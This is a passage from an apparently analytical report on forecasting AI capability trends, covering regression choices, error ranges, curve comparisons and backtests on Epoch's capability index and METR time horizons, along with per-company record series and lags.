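Once the scores are chosen and corrected, a forecaster can fit a line to them and extend it, usually with ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its standard formulas assume that each point is a separate observation whose error is as likely to be positive as negative. A running maximum violates both assumptions. It never falls and usually stays the same from one day to the next, so its points are not separate observations. A model also enters the series partly because its error was positive, and the next record then has to exceed that inflated score.

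### Why daily values give false precision

Writing out the running maximum for every day from the first to the last of the 13 reasoning-model records in Epoch AI's September 2026 table gives 636 values, all copied from the same 13 scores. Ordinary least squares on that table gives these slopes and standard errors:

| Points in the fit | Number of points | Slope (ECI points a year) | Stated standard error |
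|---|---|---|---|
| Record models | 13 | 14.2 | 0.63 |
| Daily maximum | 636 | 14.7 | 0.10 |
| Hourly maximum | 15,264 | 14.7 | 0.02 |

The standard error of a slope is

s / √(sum of (t − average t)²),

where s is the typical distance between the points and the line. Copying each value many times makes the sum under the root much larger, so the stated error shrinks although nobody has tested another model. The daily fit gives a 90% range of 14.5 to 14.8 points a year, which doesn't even include the slope from the records themselves.

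The daily slope is still usable, since it gives every day equal weight, but its error has to be estimated differently. One option is to split the series into separate leads, draw leads at random with replacement, refit the line each time, and measure how much the slope varies. With 13 leads the estimate is rough, but it should be much closer to 0.63 than to 0.10.

Even 0.63 is probably too small, because it does not directly account for the scores' error ranges or the link between one record and the next. Giving precise scores more weight does not work on this scale, because GPT-5 is an anchor with no error range. Its usual weight (one divided by the squared error) would be infinite, and the line would have to pass exactly through 150 on 7 August 2025.

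### Epoch AI's two lines

Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. In each group it kept only the models that beat all earlier ones in the same group, which left 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning records. It then fitted each line to the records' central scores by ordinary least squares.

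The reasoning line is

ECI = 137.3 + 14.2 × (years since 12 September 2024).

The non-reasoning line rises by 6.4 points a year, which Epoch rounds to 6. It stood at 132.6 on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models brought a jump of 4.7 points as well as a faster rise. At the older rate, a gain of that size would have taken about nine months.

Five of the ten non-reasoning records came after o1-mini, when a reasoning model already held the overall record. The slower line is therefore partly fitted to models that were not in the lead, and a forecaster extending the overall series should use the reasoning line.

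A single line through all 18 record models from GPT-4 onwards has almost the same slope, 13.6 points a year, but it is that steep because it spans the jump. The line puts GPT-4 at 116.9, more than nine points below its actual score.

Progress may have sped up within the period the reasoning line covers. A line through the first seven reasoning records, up to GPT-5 Pro, rises by 12.7 points a year, while a line through the last seven, starting with GPT-5 Pro, rises by 18.3. This is only a hint of acceleration, because each slope has a standard error of about 1.4 points and choosing where to split the data after looking at it exaggerates the difference. It agrees with a METR finding, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities at one company, Anthropic, have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the period before,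 with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

### What the 90% range describes

Epoch AI also drew a 90% range around each line for the next record model. It had 500 bootstrap samples of the ECI, each with slightly different scores, and fitted the trend again in every one. In sample d this gives an intercept a_d, a slope b_d and a residual standard deviation s_d, which measures how far records scatter around that line. The probability that a new record at date t scores below some value x is then the average over all samples of

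F((x − a_d − b_d·t) / s_d),

where F is the cumulative Student-t distribution. This is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, which allow for having estimated the scatter from only a few points.

Suppose there were only three samples, their lines reached 168, 170 and 173 on the date in question, and records scattered around each line with a standard deviation of 1.2. If each line were fitted to 13 records, the chance of a score below 172 would be 99.7% on the first line, about 94% on the second and 21% on the third, for an average of about 72%. Epoch averages the chances over 500 lines in the same way and takes the scores at which the average is 5% and 95%.

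The trend line reaches 169.95 on 1 January 2027, with a range of 166.2 to 176.4. An ordinary regression on the central scores alone would give a range about half as wide, from 167.3 to 172.6, so much of Epoch's range comes from uncertainty in the scores. The range extends further above the line (6.4 points) than below it (3.7), probably because the records in each refit are picked from noisier scores, which brings back the winner's curse.

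Epoch's range applies to a new record model, not to the running maximum on an arbitrary date. On most dates the leader is an older model, and how far it lies below the trend line depends on how long ago it came out, which the range doesn't account for.

The range can also include impossible values. For 3 September 2026, its lower end was 161.99, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 162.48, and neither the running maximum nor a new record could be below that score. The lower end didn't reach 162.48 until 17 September.

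A range for the running maximum on a chosen date needs a simulation:

1. Pick one of the 500 refitted lines at random.
2. Draw the waiting times between releases from the observed gaps between records.
3. Give each new model a score from the line plus random scatter, starting from the current record.
4. Raise the running maximum only when a model beats it, and note its value on the chosen date.
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles.

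If a forecaster draws the waiting times between simulated models from the gaps between real records, the simulation will produce records a little too slowly, because some simulated models will fail to set one. The forecaster can shorten the waiting times so that the simulation produces records about as often as the real series did.

Epoch takes its 90% range for the slope from the same 500 refits. That range shows how much errors in the scores could change the slope. It doesn't account for chance in which models companies finished and when they released them.

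### Eight curves on four measures

The trend need not be a straight line. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. Epoch AI measured time t in years from the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | One line for each group of models | Steady in each group, with a possible jump |
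| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | At most one change of speed |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | Speeds up by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

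A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch tested the curves on data left out of the fitting. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the later part, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, resembles what a forecaster does. For the ECI, the first training period ended in June 2024.

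Epoch scored the predictions by their root mean square error, which penalises large errors heavily. If a curve predicts 150, 152 and 154 for three models that then score 151, 154 and 156, the errors are 1, 2 and 2, so the root mean square error is √((1 + 4 + 4)/3), or 1.7 points. Epoch calculated this for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month figure as its main measure before looking at the results. To see which curves were close to the best, it dropped observations and checked whether a different curve then had the lowest error. A curve counted as one of the best if it had a lower error than the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials.

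The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The reasoning split, which has a jump followed by growth two to three times as fast, did best across the three. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the test couldn't determine the exact rate of growth. This uncertainty has little effect on six-month forecasts but a large effect on longer ones. If a line and a quadratic have the same level and slope today, and the quadratic's squared term has a coefficient c of 1 point per year squared, they differ by a quarter of a point after six months, one point after a year and nine points after three years.

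The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

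The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch knew in 2026 that reasoning models had changed the trend, but someone forecasting in June 2024 had no reason to start a second line. The test is therefore good evidence about which curve describes the data, but weaker evidence that a forecaster would have chosen that curve in advance.

### Why the earlier estimate had a different break

The earlier Epoch AI analysis, which dated the acceleration to 8 April 2024, used a line with a hinge:

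y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − h).

The slope is b before the hinge date h and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at the hinge. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one whose fit had the smallest squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points per year before the hinge (90% range 6 to 11) and 15.5 after it (90% range 13 to 18).

Epoch compared the hinge with a single line using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters and on which lower scores are better. The hinge had an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for the line, and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4. When Epoch drew 2,000 random samples from the records, the hinge had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. The data therefore support a change of speed fairly well, but not a particular date for it.

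Much of the difference between this estimate and the September one comes from the shape of the curve. The two parts of a hinged line have to meet, so a sudden jump can appear only as a steeper slope. In the September table, a line through the eight records set by reasoning models up to Gemini 3 Pro rises by 12.6 points a year. Adding the three records from April to June 2024, before the jump, raises the slope to 16.0. The same effect moves the break earlier, to months before the first reasoning model.

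The data also start at different times. The older series rises from 104.0 with Gopher in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, then gains less than two points by 9 April 2024. Its early slope of 8.3 averages a very fast stretch and a nearly flat one. The September fit starts with GPT-4, so it excludes the fast stretch. Epoch reported that leaving out models from before 2023 did not substantially change its earlier conclusions, but leaving them out can still change the slope. Later revisions to the scores and the separate entries for Gemini 1.5 Pro also account for some of the difference.

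The September version is the better starting point for a forecast because it allows for the jump in the data and doesn't rely on the scarce, very uncertain scores from before 2023.

### METR's time horizon

METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon. If the horizon H doubles every D months, then

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D), and so log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D.

The second equation is a straight line with a slope of 1/D. In the METR data that Epoch AI used for its single-break analysis, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, had a horizon of 289 minutes. That is a 54-fold increase, or 5.75 doublings, so the horizon doubled every 171 days on average. A trend fitted to all the records would give a somewhat different figure.

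Fitting the trend to the logarithm of the time horizon gives each doubling equal weight. On the original scale, the rise from GPT-5's 137 minutes to Opus 4.5's 289 would count for more than all earlier progress, and the newest and least certain estimate would dominate the fit. The logarithm also suits the errors, which METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models.

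METR compared trend shapes using models from early 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens. The data showed no slowdown, so tiny changes in the early points would have produced very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

The models in METR's trend line set records only among the models METR has tested. METR warns that its list does not cover all of the most capable models. At one point, for example, the list had no estimate for GPT-5.5.

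The doubling time depends heavily on the period the trend is fitted to. The first three figures below come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the last comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times | 23 months |
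| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 20 months |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times | 15 months |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months |

The last figure may not be strictly comparable with the others, because METR had added harder tasks by then. Still, a forecaster who used the long-run rate would predict a tenfold increase almost a year later than one who used the latest rate.

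Cotra had to choose between the long-run trend and a faster recent one in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster pace was real, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours.

The ECI trend implies a doubling time for the time horizon similar to METR's recent figure. When Epoch launched the index, a doubling corresponded to about five points. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the relation directly, as horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability on the paper's own scale. Its trend of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, a doubling about every four months. Uncertainty grows quickly once a forecaster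 converts the logarithm of the horizon back to time. The paper's three-year extrapolation gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

#### How far to trust the doubling time

In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its success curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. One cause is that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and raises the estimated horizon of a model near the top of the task range. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

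Task lengths are another source of error. About 80% of individual human completion times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be overestimated, which is another form of the winner's curse. METR estimated that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but considered the size of the correction very uncertain.

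Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope. If Opus 4.5's 289-minute horizon were 35% lower, the doubling time in the example above would be 192 days instead of 171. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

The second kind seems to be larger. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the analysis did not test, the doubling time could be wrong too.

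The logarithm of human time may also be the wrong scale for part of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models mostly crossed this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the trend line probably overstates their progress in those years compared with later ones. If so, capability has recently accelerated more than the doubling times suggest.

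### Methods that use the other models

A trend fitted only to record-setting models ignores most of the data. Epoch's September table has more than 200 models, and forecasters can also learn about the frontier from models that came close to the record and from long stretches without a new record.

**Quantile regression** fits a line that a chosen share of models fall below. For the 90th percentile, it minimizes a total penalty, to which a model adds 0.9 for each point it is above the line or 0.1 for each point it is below. Raising the line reduces the total if more than one model in ten is above it, so the total is lowest when about one in ten is. A single lucky score has little influence, because the line would be the same if that score were even higher.

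Fitting a trend line to the 90th percentile of scores assumes that the mix of models stays the same. If companies release many more small, cheap models, the 90th percentile can fall while the frontier rises. Keeping only each company's main models reduces this problem but leaves fewer points. The line also lies below the best model's score, so it reaches each threshold later, and the gap may change over time. Noise can still raise the line because it spreads out all the scores.

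**Frontier models with a noise term** come from economics, where researchers use them to compare real firms with the most efficient firm possible. For model i, released at time t_i,

y_i = a + b·t_i + v_i − u_i.

Here v_i is measurement noise, which can be positive or negative, and u_i is the model's shortfall from the frontier, which can't be negative. A score above the line must contain positive noise, so the fit does not treat every high score as real capability. This is the most direct way to deal with the winner's curse when fitting the trend.

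The method needs an assumption about how shortfalls vary, commonly that they follow the positive half of a normal curve. If the full curve has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average shortfall is 5 × √(2/π), or 4.0 points, and an ordinary line through all the models lies 4.0 points below the frontier. Assuming a different curve can give a different frontier from the same scores. Noise and shortfall are also difficult to separate if the software has to estimate both, but Epoch's published error ranges give a reasonable value for the noise. The fitted frontier is the level of a model with no shortfall, and no such model may exist on a given date. The fitted line can therefore reach a threshold earlier than the running maximum does.

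**Record likelihood** comes from sports statistics. Richard L. Smith's *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood* (1988) applied it to world records in the mile and the marathon. Smith assumed that each year's best performance varies randomly around a trend, and that a statistician sees only the years when somebody broke the record. A year without a record is still informative, because the best performance that year must have been no better than the standing record.

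For capability scores, let μ_n be the trend in period n, f the density of the best new score around that trend, and F its cumulative distribution. The likelihood multiplies one factor for each period:

- f(y_n − μ_n) if a new model set a record with score y_n;
- F(M − μ_n) if nobody did, where M is the standing record.

Suppose the record stands at 162.5 in June and nobody beats it in July or August. A fast trend predicts that the best new model will score 163.5 in July and 164.7 in August, while a slow trend predicts 162.7 and 163.2. If scores vary around either trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of two months without a record is 0.31 × 0.14, or 4%, under the fast trend and 0.46 × 0.36, or 17%, under the slow one. Those two months therefore multiply the odds of the slow trend over the fast one by four. A line fitted only to record models doesn't use this evidence, because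 it stays the same until the next record.

Smith's method assumes that performances in different periods are independent once the trend is known, and that they always vary around it in the same way. These assumptions are doubtful for AI, because a company's next model builds on its last one and a company may hold back a release until it can take the lead. The forecaster must also choose the length of a period, and a month with no serious contenders differs from a month in which several fell short of the record. When scores are available for models that didn't set a record, it is better to include those scores in the likelihood than to include only the fact that they fell short. Smith's method is most useful for old leaderboards that kept only the record scores.

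A reasonable plan for the ECI is to use the line through record models as the main forecast and check it against a statistical model of the frontier that includes a noise term. If the two differ greatly, the trend may be largely due to lucky scores or the choice of models.

### From a fitted line to a threshold date

If a line has a known level today, it reaches a threshold after

waiting time = (threshold − level) / slope.

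Suppose that the level is too high by b points. The correct waiting time is then (threshold − level + b) / slope, so the forecast is too early by

b / slope.

An error of one point shifts the date by 1/14.2 of a year, or 26 days, on the reasoning line. The shift would be 57 days on the non-reasoning line, which takes longer to rise one point. An equal error in the threshold shifts the date by the same amount in the opposite direction. A time horizon that is wrong by a factor of k shifts the date by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ k. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months at METR's latest rate.

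This example estimates when the reasoning line will reach an ECI of 180, a threshold chosen for illustration, using only the data from 1 September 2026. The line stands at 165.2 on that date, and subtracting 0.7 points for the winner's curse leaves 164.5. At 14.2 points a year, the remaining 15.5 points take 1.09 years, or 399 days, which gives 5 October 2027. Later releases were above this line.

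The forecaster then adds the uncertainties. The standard deviations below are assumptions, somewhat wider than the plain regression errors to allow for uncertain scores:

| Quantity | Central value | Standard deviation | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 164.5 | 1.5 points | 39 days |
| Slope | 14.2 a year | 1.5 points a year | 42 days |
| Threshold | 180 | 2 points | 51 days |

The first and last effects are calculated as b / slope. The slope's effect is the waiting time multiplied by the slope's proportional error, 399 × 1.5/14.2, or about 42.

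If the three errors were independent, the combined standard deviation would be √(39² + 42² + 51²), or 77 days. But the level and the slope come from the same fit. A line that is too steep is usually also too high at its recent end, and both errors make the forecast too early. For Epoch's 13 records, ordinary regression puts the correlation between the two at about 0.9 on 1 September. The combined standard deviation is then

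√(39² + 42² + 2 × 0.9 × 39 × 42 + 51²) = 94 days.

The 90% range is about 155 days either side of the central date, from early May 2027 to early March 2028. All these dates are for the trend line. For the daily maximum, adding the usual four weeks gives a central date of 2 November 2027 and a range from the end of May 2027 to early April 2028.

A simulation is more accurate than this formula because equal slope errors in opposite directions shift the crossing date by different amounts. With a slope of 15.7 instead of 14.2, the line crosses the threshold 38 days earlier, but with a slope of 12.7 it crosses 47 days later. In each run, the forecaster draws the level and slope together from one of Epoch's refits, draws a threshold from its own range, and solves for the crossing date. The forecast is the median and percentiles of the dates from thousands of runs. The simulated running maximum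 described earlier can replace the line, and the four weeks are then unnecessary.

Doubling the distance to the threshold doubles the effect of the slope error to 84 days but leaves the effects of the level and threshold errors at 39 and 51 days. The choice of curve also matters more when the threshold is farther away. If the true current rate were 18.3 points a year, as in the last seven reasoning records, the line would cover the 15.5 points in 309 days instead of 399, still well within the 90% range. For a threshold 45 points away, the two rates give dates more than eight months apart.

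## Checking against later releases and single developers

Nobody can check a forecast for late 2027 yet. But a forecaster can test the method by going back to an earlier date, making the forecast it would have produced then, and comparing that with the models that came out afterwards. The test is fair only if the method uses nothing that became available after the chosen date:

1. Use the data vintage of that date, with its gaps and errors.
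2. Fix the inclusion rules, the correction for lucky scores, the curve and the code before looking at later models.
3. Write down the threshold, and which later table will decide whether a model has crossed it.
4. Forecast a central date or score, with a range.
5. Compare the forecast with what happened, and with a simple rival such as no further progress.
6. Repeat the test from other dates, because one success may be luck.

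The code is on the list because analysts keep changing it. Epoch AI changed how it joined the two parts of its hinged trend line after someone suggested a better method. That moved the break by only one day and the slopes by about 0.1 points a year, but a larger change could improve a forecast after the fact.

### Today's table is not what a forecaster had

Three Epoch tables give different scores for the leading models of late 2025:

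| Model | Release date | Table of December 2025 | Table of about July 2026 | Table of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.33 | 150.48 | 150.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.99 | 153.43 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 152.03 | 153.75 | 153.31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | no score | 154.72 | 155.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | 152.88 | 150.71 | 151.73 |

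At the end of 2025, a forecaster would have seen Google DeepMind's models in first and second place and a record of 153.99. In the September table, OpenAI holds the record for the end of 2025 with 155.07. The 1.1-point difference equals about four weeks of progress and comes mainly from a model that had no score in December.

Epoch AI says that the ECI's fluctuations rarely change the ranking much, which is probably true of the ranking as a whole. But a point or two often decides which model holds the record, and revisions of that size are common near the top. Epoch AI also says that its history of record holders doesn't account for revisions since each model's release.

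New test results and refits cause some of these revisions, and changes of method cause others. Earlier in 2026, as Aigazine reported, Epoch stopped scoring each configuration of a model separately and began using the model's best results across all settings. It adopted the Bayesian method in November.

The anchors limit how far back a fair test can go. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so a scale that fixes GPT-5 at 150 cannot have existed before then. A test that starts in 2024 has to use scores from a later fit, which contain information from models that did not yet exist. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors, so a forecaster should record them beside the threshold. On a scale with different anchors, 180 points would represent a different level of capability.

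Time horizons differ between sources as well. The METR data that Epoch AI used in December 2025 give OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 91 minutes, but METR's paper put it at around 110. If the horizon doubles every 171 days, that gap equals 46 days of progress.

Developers' own figures can change within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m., gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m., OpenAI had changed that figure and four others. A spokesperson said that the corrected numbers were OpenAI's best estimate of the model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run. Anyone building a series from such announcements should save a copy of the page with each number.

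### A forecast from the December 2025 table

The December table allows a fairer test. The example below gives two dates for when a model will pass 160 points, both calculated from Epoch's published scores and slopes. Neither is Epoch's own forecast.

Epoch's hinged line from that time rises by 15.5 points a year after the break and reaches 160 on 1 April 2026. A straight line through the eight reasoning-model records in the same table rises by 13.5 points a year and reaches 160 on 10 May. The straight line benefits somewhat from hindsight, because Epoch didn't adopt a separate trend for reasoning models until 2026.

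In the September 2026 table, the first model above 160 is GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. But Tech Jack Solutions reported an ECI of only 159 for it soon after its release. In June, ProPakistani gave 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Claude Fable 5, so on the scores of that month the first model clearly above 160 was Fable 5, released on 9 June. The choice of table changes the verdict on both forecasts:

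| Line fitted to the December 2025 table | Reaches 160 | If the crossing was on 23 April | If the crossing was on 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's hinged line | 1 April | 22 days early | 69 days early |
| Line through reasoning records | 10 May | 17 days late | 30 days early |

The straight line rose slightly too slowly for the later scores and too fast for the earlier ones. Someone who saw both tables before choosing which to judge by could make either line look better.

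A forecaster can prevent this by choosing in advance which table will decide, for example the first one published at least 90 days after a model's release. By then, testers will have finished testing most leading models. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the 90-day mark fell on 22 July. Epoch's table from about that time lists the model at 161.29, so the crossing would probably be dated 23 April.

### Testing the September 2026 projection

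Epoch's next projection used data from 1 September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had scores. It gives a central value and a 90% range for a new record model on each date.

A model's score should be compared with the projection for the day the model came out. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) supports that date, since a leaderboard already had a score for the model on 10 November. For 9 November, Epoch AI's weekly values imply a projection of 167.9, with a range from 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is rounded to a whole number, so it could be just inside the range or just outside it. Using the projection for 26 November, which is 168.6 with a range from 165.0 to 174.7, would put the score inside the range.

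GPT-6 Astra was out by 4 September, the date of Fortune's article. The projection for the start of September is 165.3, with a range from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee gave Astra 166, and *The Epoch Brief* later gave it 169, both within that range.

The next table adds some rival forecasts, all calculated from the September data:

| Forecast | GPT-6 Astra, early September | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
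| No further progress | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Epoch's reasoning line | 165.3 | 167.9 |
| Line through the last seven records | 167.5 | 170.9 |
| Reported score | 166, later 169 | 174 |

Epoch's line was much more accurate than assuming no progress, but it was too low for both models. It does not reach 174 until mid-April 2027, about five months after Fable 5.2 arrived. The steeper line through the last seven records came closer, except on Astra's first score, which both lines missed by less than two points. This adds to the evidence that progress has sped up since late 2025.

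That evidence is still weak because it comes from only two models, and a single error in the level of the line would make the forecasts for both too low. Hong names GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI, but Astra would add a third test only if it set a new record.

The scale may also have changed between the forecast and the scores. Epoch AI published the Bayesian method on 4 November, five days before Fable 5.2 came out. The typical change of about a point is enough to move Fable 5.2 into or out of the range.

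A forecaster can estimate such a shift from models that appear in both tables. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.06 points in the September table and 162 in Lee's comparison. If every leading model's score rose by the same 0.9 points, Astra's first score of 166 corresponds to 165.1 on the September scale, almost exactly on Epoch's line. But one rounded score is not enough for a reliable correction. A better estimate is the median change among ten or more models near the top, excluding the anchors, whose scores are fixed.

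### Would one company's series have done as well?

Following OpenAI alone would have worked well in the reasoning-model era. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records in the September table and trailed another company for only 39 of the 635 days between the first and last records.

Tracking OpenAI alone would have worked much less well for the models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning. OpenAI set only 4 of the 10 records in that group, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind set 3 each. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's best non-reasoning model trailed for 292 of 716 days. Just before GPT-4.5 came out, it was 6.4 points behind, which is about a year of progress at that group's slower rate.

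OpenAI's series is also a worse substitute on other scales. In the METR data from December 2025, OpenAI's longest time horizon is 162 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The error range for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so this lead is uncertain.

The backtest in the table below shows how much the choice of company can matter. It takes the running maximum of each group's reasoning models released by the end of 2025 and extends a straight line through the records to 160 points. The last column shows the slope with all models up to 1 September 2026. The calculations use the revised scores of September 2026, so they compare the series with one another but don't show what a forecaster could have known in 2025.

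| Series | Slope through 2025 | Line reaches 160 | Group first passed 160 | Slope to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 13.1 | 21 May 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 14.2 |
| OpenAI | 13.2 | 15 May 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 14.1 |
| All except OpenAI | 13.0 | 16 July 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 13.9 |
| Anthropic | 10.6 | 12 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 15.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 18.7 | 18 March 2026 | not by 1 September | 12.4 |

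The forecast for all developers was 28 days late, and the one for OpenAI was 22 days late. Using Anthropic's series to predict the first crossing by any company would have given a date almost eight months late. Google DeepMind's series gave a date 36 days before the first crossing, but that company had reached only 157.1 by September.

A forecast for one threshold is weak evidence because the error varies between thresholds. With the same line for all developers, the forecast for 156 points is a week early and the one for 162 is more than five weeks late. These dates are also for when the line through the records reaches each threshold. Adding the usual four weeks for the daily maximum would make the forecast for 160 about eight weeks late.

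The slopes are more informative than any one date. Adding the 2026 models changed the combined slope by 1.1 points a year, but it changed Anthropic's by 4.9 and Google DeepMind's by 6.3. Leaving out OpenAI, the company with the most records, hardly changes the combined slope, but the series then passes 160 points 47 days later.

### Why a company's slope differs from the frontier's

Let f(t) be the overall running maximum and g(t) the company's distance behind it. The company's own running maximum is

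c(t) = f(t) − g(t),

so its slope is the frontier's slope minus the rate at which the gap is growing. A company that closes a six-point gap in a year gains six points more than the frontier does. It can't keep doing so, because once the gap is closed, the company can grow faster only by pulling the frontier up with it.

A developer's slope can be too steep when it includes a period of catching up to the record, as Google DeepMind's does. Its first reasoning model in the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 6.5 points below the record at release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record ten weeks later. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lowers Google DeepMind's slope through 2025 from 18.7 points a year to 13.8, close to the slope for all developers.

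Anthropic fell behind in the same period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.9 points below the record at its release in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.1 points below in November. The gap grew by 2.2 points in nine months, or about 3 points a year. Subtracting that from the frontier's slope of 13.1 points a year gives 10.1, close to Anthropic's fitted slope of 10.6. Anthropic then caught up, and a forecaster who had extended its slower trend missed the recovery.

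A short series makes these errors worse. Anthropic has only five records through 2025, and an ordinary regression gives a 90% range of 6 to 15 points a year for its slope. That range includes the slope for all developers, so the data never showed that Anthropic was improving more slowly over the long run.

The combined series is smoother because another company can set new records when one stalls. In the September data, records typically lie 1.2 points from the line for all developers combined, compared with 1.3 for OpenAI, 1.9 for Anthropic and 3.0 for Google DeepMind.

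### How far each company is behind

A company's lag is the time between the day the overall running maximum first reached a score and the day the company's own model did. The next table gives the lag for each company's best model as of 1 September 2026:

| Company | Best model | ECI | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | none |
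| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 133 days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 161 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 150 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 188 days |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 189 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 181 days |

A small difference in score can change a lag measured this way by weeks. DeepSeek's model scored 155.18, just above GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07. If it had scored 0.2 points lower, its lag would be 245 days instead of 189. Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's slope gives a steadier figure. DeepSeek was 7.3 points behind the record, and at 14.2 points per year that gap is 0.51 years, or 188 days.

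A long lag may also reflect a company's release schedule more than its ability. Google DeepMind's best model in the table belongs to its Flash line, and the table has no new Gemini Pro model after February 2026. A larger model might have been nearly finished.

Lags also change too much for a forecaster to treat them as constant:

| Anthropic model | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 69 days |
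| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 52 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 127 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | 166 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 109 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 84 days |
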